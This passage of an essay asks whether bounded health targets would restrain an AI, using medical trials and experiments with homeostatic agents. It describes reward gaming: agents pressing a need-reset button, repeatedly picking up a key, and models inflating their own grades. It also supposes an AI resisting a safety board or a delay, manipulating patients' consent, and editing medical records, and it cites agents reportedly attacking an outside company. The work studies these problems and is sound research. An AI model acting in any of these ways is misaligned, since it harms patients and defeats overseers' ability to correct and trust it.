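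The trials are therefore poor evidence against health as a target. An AI that aimed at health itself would have counted the extra deaths in ACCORD against the treatment and stopped it, as the safety board did. But designers can't give an AI health itself as a target. They have to give it measurements, and the obvious ceiling for a measurement is its normal value. The trials show that people acting in good faith, after years of research, can still choose a target that kills patients.

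The ceiling did some good, since nobody in the strict arm of NICE-SUGAR was aiming at a blood sugar of zero, which would have been fatal. The range of 4.5 to 6.0 was a homeostatic target, the kind that looked safest in the earlier example of blood sugar. But such a target penalizes overshooting without preventing it, and the stricter target required more precision than the doctors had. A doctor who aims at 4.5 has a margin of only 2.3 above severe hypoglycaemia, compared with 5.8 for one who stops the insulin at around 8.0.

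The doctors also often missed their targets. Average blood sugar in the strict group was 6.4, above the top of the target range, and CHOIR's patients reached an average haemoglobin of only 12.6 instead of 13.5. A more capable agent would presumably control both better. It might avoid the harm caused by clumsy treatment, but if the target were mistaken, it would also come closer to reaching it than the doctors did.

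### Looking for disease in South Korea

Thyroid cancer in South Korea comes closer to a test of health itself as a target, because cancer is a disease and not just an abnormal reading. The national cancer screening programme that the government began in 1999 didn't include the thyroid, but ultrasound was cheap, and many clinics scanned the necks of people who came for other tests. *Nationwide cohort study on the epidemiology and survival outcomes of thyroid cancer* reports that by 2011 the rate of new diagnoses was 15 times that of 1993. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* gives rates of 46.6 per 100,000 people in 2006 and 115.0 in 2012, with no corresponding change in deaths.

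The rise in thyroid cancer diagnoses probably came from doctors finding small cancers that had always been there and would never have troubled anyone. If the disease itself had become that much more common, deaths should have risen too, unless treatment had improved at the same pace. *A decade of thyroidology* describes a study by Ahn and colleagues which found that regions with more screening had more diagnoses, while deaths stayed low and unchanged. *A qualitative study of women's views on overdiagnosis and screening* reports that tumours under a centimetre across rose from 6% of those detected in 1962 to 43% in 2009.

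Cardiologists had changed the definition of high blood pressure, but here doctors kept the definition of cancer and looked harder for it. On Boorse's theory even one dead cell is pathology, so a tiny tumour is too, and an AI told to remove all pathology would have tried to find every one. But patients who have their whole thyroid removed lose a working organ and have to take hormones for life, and some also suffer complications. By Boorse's own standard, many of them became less healthy. An AI that tried to minimize the number of untreated cancers would still remove the tumour, whereas one that weighed the patient's overall functioning would often leave it alone. So even here the harm came from attending to one part of health at the expense of the rest.

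Diagnoses fell to 63.5 per 100,000 by 2015, after doctors and the public began to worry about overdiagnosis. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* reports that deaths from the disease were at their lowest in 2013 and then rose significantly until 2018. It calls for more research into whether doctors had begun to overlook dangerous cancers. If they had, the right amount of searching lies somewhere between the two policies, and doctors can't work out where from the definition of disease.

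### Consent and the doctor's role

In many countries a patient with a gangrenous foot may refuse an amputation, even if he will die without it, and a doctor who operates anyway commits an assault. This rule comes from the belief that people have authority over their own bodies, not from the idea of health, which would favour the amputation. The limits of a doctor's role have a similar source. A doctor who thinks mountaineering is unhealthy can say so, but she has no power to close the mountains, and the concept of health doesn't explain why she shouldn't have that power.

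Consent protects patients only from treatment they don't want. In NICE-SUGAR, 26 patients in the strict group and 22 in the other group stopped the treatment at their own or their relatives' request. It is unsurprising that these numbers are almost equal, since hardly any patient could have noticed that one target was more dangerous. In South Korea, people with high incomes had more thyroid screening, which many of them had presumably asked for, as well as more diagnoses and more complications after surgery.

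A very capable AI could weaken consent further. If its score depended on treating people, each refusal would lower that score, giving the AI a reason to describe the treatment in whatever way got people to agree. It might also find plans that need nobody's individual consent, such as adding a drug to the water supply. Designers should forbid treatment without informed consent, but this rule would be an addition to the health target, which itself gives the AI no reason to follow the spirit of the rule.

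### The duty not to harm

The duty not to harm is more closely connected with health, because most of the harm a doctor can do is to somebody's health. But the duty goes further than a health target would. A surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs. The duty restricts what doctors may do to each person, whatever the effect on total health. An AI that maximized total health would respect this duty only if its designers made it a separate rule, and they would then have the same problem defining "harm" that they already had defining "extreme".

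Doctors in NICE-SUGAR seem to have acted on this duty. They withdrew 115 patients from strict blood sugar control and only 48 from the other treatment. They knew which treatment each patient was getting, so some may have been reacting to their own doubts about strict control, but they were also seeing many more dangerously low readings under it. Doctors' objections also kept 1,094 eligible patients from enrolling in the trial.

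But a doctor can avoid a harm only if she can see it. Among a hundred patients like those in the trial, about 25 would die with the looser target and 27 or 28 with the stricter one. No doctor could detect this difference from memory, because chance alone can change the number of deaths on a ward by more than that. Detecting it took a trial of more than six thousand patients. An AI with access to everyone's records might notice such harms much sooner than doctors do, if its objective gives it a reason to look.

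### Scarce time and money

Strict control of blood sugar is a lot of work for nurses, and Finfer and colleagues list the extra resources it requires among the reasons many hospitals had not adopted it. Epoetin alfa is expensive, and Singh and colleagues point out that larger doses raise the cost without improving patients' quality of life. In both cases, a hospital that only wanted to save money would have spared its patients some harm.

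This was luck, because scarcity limits good treatments as readily as bad ones and has nothing to do with the idea of health. The Korean case shows what can happen when such a constraint disappears. Once neck scans were cheap and quick, doctors had little practical reason not to do them, and diagnoses multiplied.

Of all the restraints on doctors, limited resources seem the least likely to restrain a very capable AI, because people would build such a system largely to make expensive things cheap. Designers could give it a fixed budget of money, computing power or nurses' time, but the budget would limit the AI only as long as it could not earn more money or find ways to do without the nurses.

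### Many practitioners who disagree

Strict control of blood sugar in intensive care became popular after it reduced deaths in a 2001 trial of 1,548 patients in a single surgical unit. A second trial at the same hospital found no reduction in deaths. According to *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*, professional bodies nevertheless recommended the practice, based mainly on these two studies, and many doctors adopted it fairly quickly. *Quantity Over Quality* describes how an American programme for improving surgery made strict control one of its measures of care, which then spread to patients who hadn't had surgery.

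*Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand before and after the NICE-SUGAR* found that intensive care units there had never adopted the strict target, and that the trial's looser target closely matched what they were already doing. The doctors' reluctance protected their patients and let researchers compare the new policy with an established alternative.

Suppose 38,000 patients are in intensive care and every hospital adopts the strict target. At one extra death for every 38 patients, 1,000 extra patients die, and nothing looks wrong because every hospital has the same death rate. If half the hospitals refuse, 500 extra patients die, and anyone who compares the two groups of hospitals might discover that the target caused those deaths.

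Doctors disagree because they trained in different places, read different journals and answer to different employers, not because of anything in the idea of health. A single AI running a health service would not disagree with itself, and neither would a thousand copies of the same model. Designers could use several systems built by different teams, but systems trained on the same medical literature might well share its errors. NICE-SUGAR had a little of this uniformity, because doctors at all 42 hospitals followed treatment algorithms on a shared website. Finfer and colleagues mention a specific effect of their algorithm as one possible explanation of their results.

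### Slow feedback and correction

Doctors eventually corrected these mistakes. American guidelines relaxed the blood sugar target for critically ill patients in 2009, the year NICE-SUGAR appeared and eight years after the trial that made strict control popular. *Erythropoiesis-stimulating agent dosing, haemoglobin and ferritin levels in UK haemodialysis patients 2005–13* reports that British authorities lowered the haemoglobin target for kidney patients to between 10 and 12 grams per decilitre after CHOIR and two other trials. When ACCORD's intensive treatment ended, the investigators wrote to all participants and moved the intensive group to standard treatment.

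An AI that cared about health would have a reason to want such corrections, because it can't improve people's health without finding out which treatments work. To that extent, the restraint follows from the target. This reason disappears if the AI cares about a proxy. For a system rewarded for low HbA1c, the deaths in ACCORD would have been irrelevant, and a safety board that ended the treatment would have been an obstacle.

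Correction also depends on how fast a treatment spreads. The extra deaths in ACCORD took more than three years to become clear, and by then about five thousand people had received the treatment. Medicine spreads new treatments slowly, which has much the same effect that Marklund and colleagues hope to achieve by limiting an AI's capability. An AI that could give a new drug to a billion people within a month would have treated them all long before anyone could observe a harm that takes three years to appear. It might be able to predict the harm, or run better trials than people do, but it couldn't make a slow disease develop faster. Its designers could require it to treat a small group first and wait. If the drug turned out to be good, though, people it could have saved would die during the wait, so an AI that was confident in the drug would have a reason to resist the delay.

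### Whether a recognizable end point helps

Most of these restraints would be useless if nobody could tell when treatment had gone wrong. Someone who thinks the ceiling matters can reply that doctors are easy to supervise because everyone roughly agrees on what health is. A man whose broken leg has mended can see that he no longer needs a surgeon. If the surgeon wants to keep operating, the man and the hospital will ask why. A system that maximized welfare could always say that one more operation would make his life slightly better, and that might be true.

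Kidney medicine gives this reply some support. British specialists use the *Renal association clinical practice guideline on Anaemia of Chronic Kidney Disease*, which recommends that hospitals record what proportion of patients on drugs like epoetin alfa have a haemoglobin level above 12. An auditor can use this figure alone to spot a hospital that is probably overtreating patients. It is hard to think of a similar figure that would show an AI had given people too much welfare.

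But 12 is below the normal level. If auditors had relied on normal functioning, they would have told hospitals to give more of the drug until patients reached 13 or 14. They learned to stop earlier because trials had counted strokes, heart attacks and deaths. People could recognize the harm because they agreed about what is bad for patients. Those supervising a welfare target could rely on the same agreement, since everyone considers a fatal stroke bad for the person who has it.

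The reply is more convincing for people who are already well. Doctors and welfare maximizers would look for the same signs of failure in a patient below the norm, while only the health target gives a patient above it a simple reason to send the doctor away. That reason would also be useful with an AI, provided the patient could ask it to stop and somebody could make it stop. More than nine in ten of the NICE-SUGAR patients were on ventilators when they entered the trial, and they depended on relatives, doctors and a monitoring board to have treatment stopped.

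## Experiments with AI agents given bounded targets

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, wants designers to build AI systems that are not inclined to go further than necessary. This would help when a person can't tell the system to stop, as with a patient on a ventilator. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, he argues that an agent should have several homeostatic targets at once, like an animal that needs food, water and rest. He and others have tested simple agents with such targets.

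### Several needs at once

Pihlakas points out that an excess of something good can harm the need it serves. Someone who eats far too much damages their own nutrition as well as their other interests. An agent with a homeostatic target therefore has to actively avoid excess, which is a stricter requirement than limiting its effort.

He also expects that having several targets will limit how far the agent pursues any one of them. Eating twice as much as usual doesn't make up for having nothing to drink, so the agent should turn to whichever need is furthest from its target. When every need is close enough to its target, the agent can rest. If somebody asks for 100 paperclips, such an agent makes roughly 100 and doesn't keep looking for tiny improvements.

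The score he suggests adds up squared distances from each target:

−[*w*₁(*x*₁ − *s*₁)² + *w*₂(*x*₂ − *s*₂)² + …]

Here *x* is the present level of a need, *s* is its set point, and *w* is its importance. If an agent is 4 units short of food and 1 unit short of water, and both needs matter equally, its score is −17. One unit of food would raise the score to −10, while one unit of water would raise it only to −16, so the agent eats first. When both needs are at their set points, the score is 0, its maximum.

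This formula doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop acting once a level averages its set point. The average penalty for a fluctuating level is the squared distance between its average and the set point, plus its variance. If a patient's blood sugar has a set point of 6 and alternates between 4 and 8, its average is 6 but the average penalty is 4. An agent that could narrow the swings to between 5.5 and 6.5 would cut the penalty to 0.25, so it would have a reason to control the patient's meals very closely. This is another form of Bostrom's worry about agents making success more certain. Removing the penalty within a range around the set point would eliminate much of this incentive, but only while the agent was confident of staying inside the range.

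Pihlakas sees a related danger in safety rules. An agent with too strong a rule against causing harm might use enormous resources checking that it had caused none, so he wants the value of further checks to diminish too. He also warns that an unreachable target would take up all the agent's attention because it would always be the furthest from satisfied, much like the incurable patient who takes up whole hospitals. Some needs also recur, so a target with a ceiling at every moment can still require endless work over the years. For example, a person who has had enough novelty today will want more tomorrow.

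### Rewarding relief

Designers can also reward an agent for each reduction in its distance from the set points, instead of penalizing the distance. Metoyer takes this idea from a 2014 paper by Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin. As in the blood sugar example, the rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so their total can never exceed the starting distance.

Agents usually discount later rewards, which lowers the total further if relief comes slowly. For example, a patient's blood sugar might start 8 units above the healthy range, and an agent might value each step's reward at 99% of the step before. Treatment that removes the whole excess immediately would then earn a reward of 8, and the same treatment one step later would earn 7.92.

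However, the cap limits only the reward, and it applies whether the measured distance falls because the patient has recovered or because the agent has altered the reading.

### Agents that could eat too much

In the gridworld experiments in *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024), an agent searches a five-by-five board for food. In the simplest version, it scores points for eating and can never eat too much. Other versions add wandering predators, a penalty when the agent's food level rises above or falls below a healthy range, or a need for drink as well as food.

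Pihlakas trained agents with DQN, PPO and A2C, three standard algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Each agent trained for about a million steps. He also tested the language model GPT-4o mini, which received a text description of the board, and a program that followed rules he wrote by hand. The table gives average scores on boards whose layout changed between rounds. The DQN and PPO scores are for the simplest of the three neural networks he tried.

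| Agent | Unlimited food | Food and predators | Food within a range | Food and drink within ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.85 | −3.81 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| DQN | 19.88 | 19.00 | −90.68 | −182.10 |
| PPO | 6.14 | −22.12 | −92.28 | −184.48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.95 | −67.25 | −92.75 | −185.50 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 18.19 | 8.20 | 16.12 |

The DQN results are the most informative. These agents learned to gather food and avoid predators about as well as the hand-written program, but once they could eat too much, they did no better than an agent that moved at random. The program's score shows that the task was feasible. When Pihlakas kept the board the same throughout training and testing, the DQN score rose to −72.91, still very poor.

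These results show that standard agents can find it hard to learn when to stop, but they are weak evidence that the agents tended towards excess. An average score of about −92 could come from either overeating or starving. The version with a healthy range still gave points for eating, so the agents had to balance a homeostatic target against an open-ended one. GPT-4o mini also did worse than random moves in the task with predators, where eating had no upper limit, so its trouble wasn't confined to bounded targets. It had only one trial on each task because of the cost.

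Pihlakas adds that in some experiments DQN agents did notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%. An average can hide such failures, which might matter more than the average for a system in charge of patients.

### Language models that kept eating

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) used only numbers, with no board, to test GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small language models from 2024, in ten runs of 100 steps on each task. At every step, the model received its current level of some bodily need and replied with the number of potatoes it would eat. Random changes also pushed the level up or down. The model couldn't reply with a negative number, so if the level was too high, it had to wait.

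Both models mostly kept a single need near its target, but with two independent needs they sometimes pushed one further and further beyond its range. Pihlakas and Kuriakose call this runaway behaviour and say it often began after many sensible steps, while the model still had plenty of room for the history of the run.

In one run, GPT-4o mini was within five units of both set points at step 41, but it kept feeding the second need, which finished 227 units too high. In another run, it ate for that need in portions of 15, 20, 25 and so on, with a few interruptions, until the portion reached 325 at step 99 and the level was 10,984 above its set point. In a third run, the model mostly waited while an excess of 48 fell to 31, but then it started eating five units a step and ended with an excess of 131.

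Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't give failure rates. They read the logs by hand to find recurring patterns, and published the data so others can count the failures. Some runs succeeded to the end. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta write that once the models flip, they "usually do not recover".

Much the same thing happened in a task without a ceiling, so the ceiling doesn't seem to have caused the trouble. At each step, the models divided ten units of harvesting between two resources. Neither resource had a limit, but each extra unit of a resource added less to the score than the one before, so keeping the totals balanced scored better. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split its harvesting between the two, then from step 11 put everything into the first. It ended with 1,076 units of the first and 154 of the second. A sentence in the instructions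 recommending balance helped, but didn't prevent every failure.

These results cast some doubt on Pihlakas's proposal, since he expected several needs to restrain one another and the models did worse with two than with one. He and Kuriakose suggest that the models' training is part of the reason. If a system learns from a plain sum of scores, ten points on one measure and none on the other are worth as much as five on each, so the system can neglect one measure and still get the same total. They recommend training with scores that level off or fall as a measure keeps rising, so that a system does best by balancing the measures.

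Pihlakas and Kuriakose also offer a simpler hypothesis for the growing portions, which is that the model was copying the pattern in its own recent answers, not trying to get as much food as possible. A language model predicts how a text will continue, and 35 is a likely continuation of 15, 20, 25 and 30. They say that the behaviour they wanted also earned the most reward, so a model that ran away was losing reward. An agent that maximized its reward would have stopped eating. "Runaway" therefore describes what the behaviour looked like, but the experiment doesn't establish that the models had adopted an open-ended goal.

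### Satisfied without solving the task

Metoyer gave an agent a way to appear to satisfy its needs without meeting them, which none of these tests had done. In a maze called DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earns up to 1 point, with slightly less for taking longer. The agent also has three needs, which it relieves by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Relief earns at most 0.75 points in total and should lead the agent towards the goal, because reaching the goal requires picking up the key and opening the door.

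Some agents also had a button that set all three needs to zero. Metoyer trained the agents with PPO for two million steps per run, and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in the maze at least 90% of the time near the end. Agents solved the maze in 2 of 80 runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it. In a second maze, KeyCorridor, they solved 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it. Metoyer had predicted 6 of 20 with the button.

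For one DoorKey setting, Metoyer also trained agents that had no needs and earned a reward only for reaching the goal. They solved the maze in 11 of 20 runs. Adding needs, with a reward for satisfying them, raised this to 20 when agents could relieve the needs only by acting in the maze, but lowered it to 1 when they could also reset the needs with the button.

It would be natural to conclude that the agents preferred the button to the goal because the button paid better, but it didn't. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75, whatever it does with the button. The shortest route through a typical DoorKey maze takes 17 steps, so the goal is worth

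1 − 0.9 × 17/640 ≈ 0.976.

An agent can collect most of both rewards by pressing the button at the start and then walking to the goal. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each maze, and in every one, an agent that pressed the button once or twice and solved the maze would have earned at least 1.46 after discounting. The trained DoorKey agents earned about 0.7.

So the best policy under this reward would have solved the maze, and the agents failed because of how they learned. They had not become addicted to the button. Where the needs grew slowly, they pressed it on 6% to 10% of steps, less often than an agent choosing at random among its seven actions would. Their behaviour was close to random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. In 79 of the 80 runs with the button, the agent reached the goal at least once, but usually by luck, and it rarely learned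 to do so again.

Metoyer offers an untested explanation. An agent that acts almost at random will press the button often enough to keep its needs low, so it already collects nearly all the satisfaction reward available. It constantly receives small rewards for relief, but receives the reward for the goal so rarely that this reward has little influence on what it learns.

Penalizing agents for pressing the button solved the problem when the penalty was large enough. With a penalty of 0.01 points a press, agents solved DoorKey in 3 of 20 runs. At 0.1 points, they solved it in all 20, though they learned more slowly than agents with no button. Metoyer had expected a penalty of 0.1 to leave most runs unsolved. A modest penalty could work because the button added little for an agent that knew the maze. In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stopped using the button once the penalty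 exceeded about 0.011 points a press.

An AI rewarded for bringing patients' readings to normal might have such a button if it could edit the medical records. Metoyer's results suggest that it could then learn to leave its patients untreated, which would be less dramatic than taking over a power grid but still bad. Having several targets would give little protection if one edit satisfied them all, as the button did. Designers could penalize edits, but only the kinds they had foreseen and could detect, whereas Metoyer knew exactly which action was the button.

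### Capped and uncapped rewards compared

Metoyer also looked at a way to exploit the reward without a button. An agent could drop the key and pick it up again whenever its need to pick things up had grown. In DoorKey, no agents did this persistently when their needs grew slowly, but 18 of 20 did at the fastest growth rate in that round of tests. The strategy was poor even by the agents' own reward, because their other needs went unmet.

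Metoyer gave some agents a fixed payment every time they picked something up or moved a door, with no limit on the total. All 20 exploited this, picking up the key about 297 times an episode. Under the same training settings, no agent with a capped reward did so in 100 runs with various growth rates and reward sizes. This comparison is the best evidence from these experiments that a cap can reduce an agent's incentive to go to extremes.

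However, the result depends on whether PPO rescales its estimates of how good each action was, as it commonly does so that small and large rewards have a similar influence. The comparison comes from runs without rescaling. With rescaling, many agents exploited the capped reward too (27 of 60 in one set of runs, compared with none of 60 without it). Rescaling can't simply be left out, because without it, agents that had only the reward for the goal never learned DoorKey. In KeyCorridor, agents tried repeated pick-ups early in training and then stopped.

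Metoyer's single-author preprint tests one learning algorithm in two small mazes, with nearly the same settings throughout. The exploration settings stayed fixed, though they might matter a great deal for agents that behave almost at random. Metoyer calculated what the best policies would earn only after the experiments. Because of a programming fault, the agents got no credit for opening doors during the first episodes of training. Of the 23 hypotheses Metoyer wrote down before the relevant runs, 9 failed, including a formula for predicting which agents would exploit repeated pick-ups. Reporting these failures makes the work more trustworthy, but the failures also show how hard it is to predict what even a simple agent will do with a bounded reward.

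### More capable systems

SITAlign, a method published in 2025, applies satisficing to language models as they write. It looks for the reply that scores highest on one measure, such as helpfulness, among those that reach a set threshold on others, such as harmlessness. It therefore still maximizes one measure, unlike Simon's satisficer, which would accept any reply that was good enough on all of them. If the threshold were set on health and the main measure were welfare, the method would resemble Crisp's proposal to bring everyone up to a decent level and then produce as much welfare as possible. SITAlign concerns single replies, so it has little bearing on what an agent would do over months of running a hospital.

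Other research has found language models exploiting their scores. Metoyer cites a 2025 paper in which David Africa and Hans Ting observed that models grading themselves inflated their grades when the grades determined their reward. In 2026 Ömer Veysel Çağatan and Xuandong Zhao tested language-model agents in text versions of small gridworlds. Reinforcement learning locked the agents into locally rewarding strategies before they had discovered safer ones. Metoyer knows of no closer parallel to the agents with the button. In one of those tasks, however, the exploit also earned the higher score.

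OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its agents had probably attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, during a July evaluation with a finite maximum score. This suggests that a finite maximum is not enough to keep capable agents from drastic action, but the connection to bounded targets is only an inference, since nobody ran the same evaluation with an open-ended score.

No experiment so far has given a very capable agent health itself as its target. Pihlakas's and Metoyer's agents could only move around a small board or choose a number of potatoes, so they had no way to seize a hospital, even if that would have been the best plan. They also fell well short of maximizing their own rewards. A more competent agent in Metoyer's maze would have pressed the button once or twice and gone on to the goal, whereas Bostrom's paperclip maker is dangerous because it is so competent. A strong agent might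 therefore avoid the weak agents' problems, or have additional ones.

A closer test would put a capable agent in charge of a simulated health service, let it choose between ordinary care and several drastic plans, and compare its choices under capped and uncapped scores. Researchers would still have to write a formula for the simulated patients' health. They could learn how the agent responds to a cap on that formula, but not whether the formula omits something that matters to real people's health.
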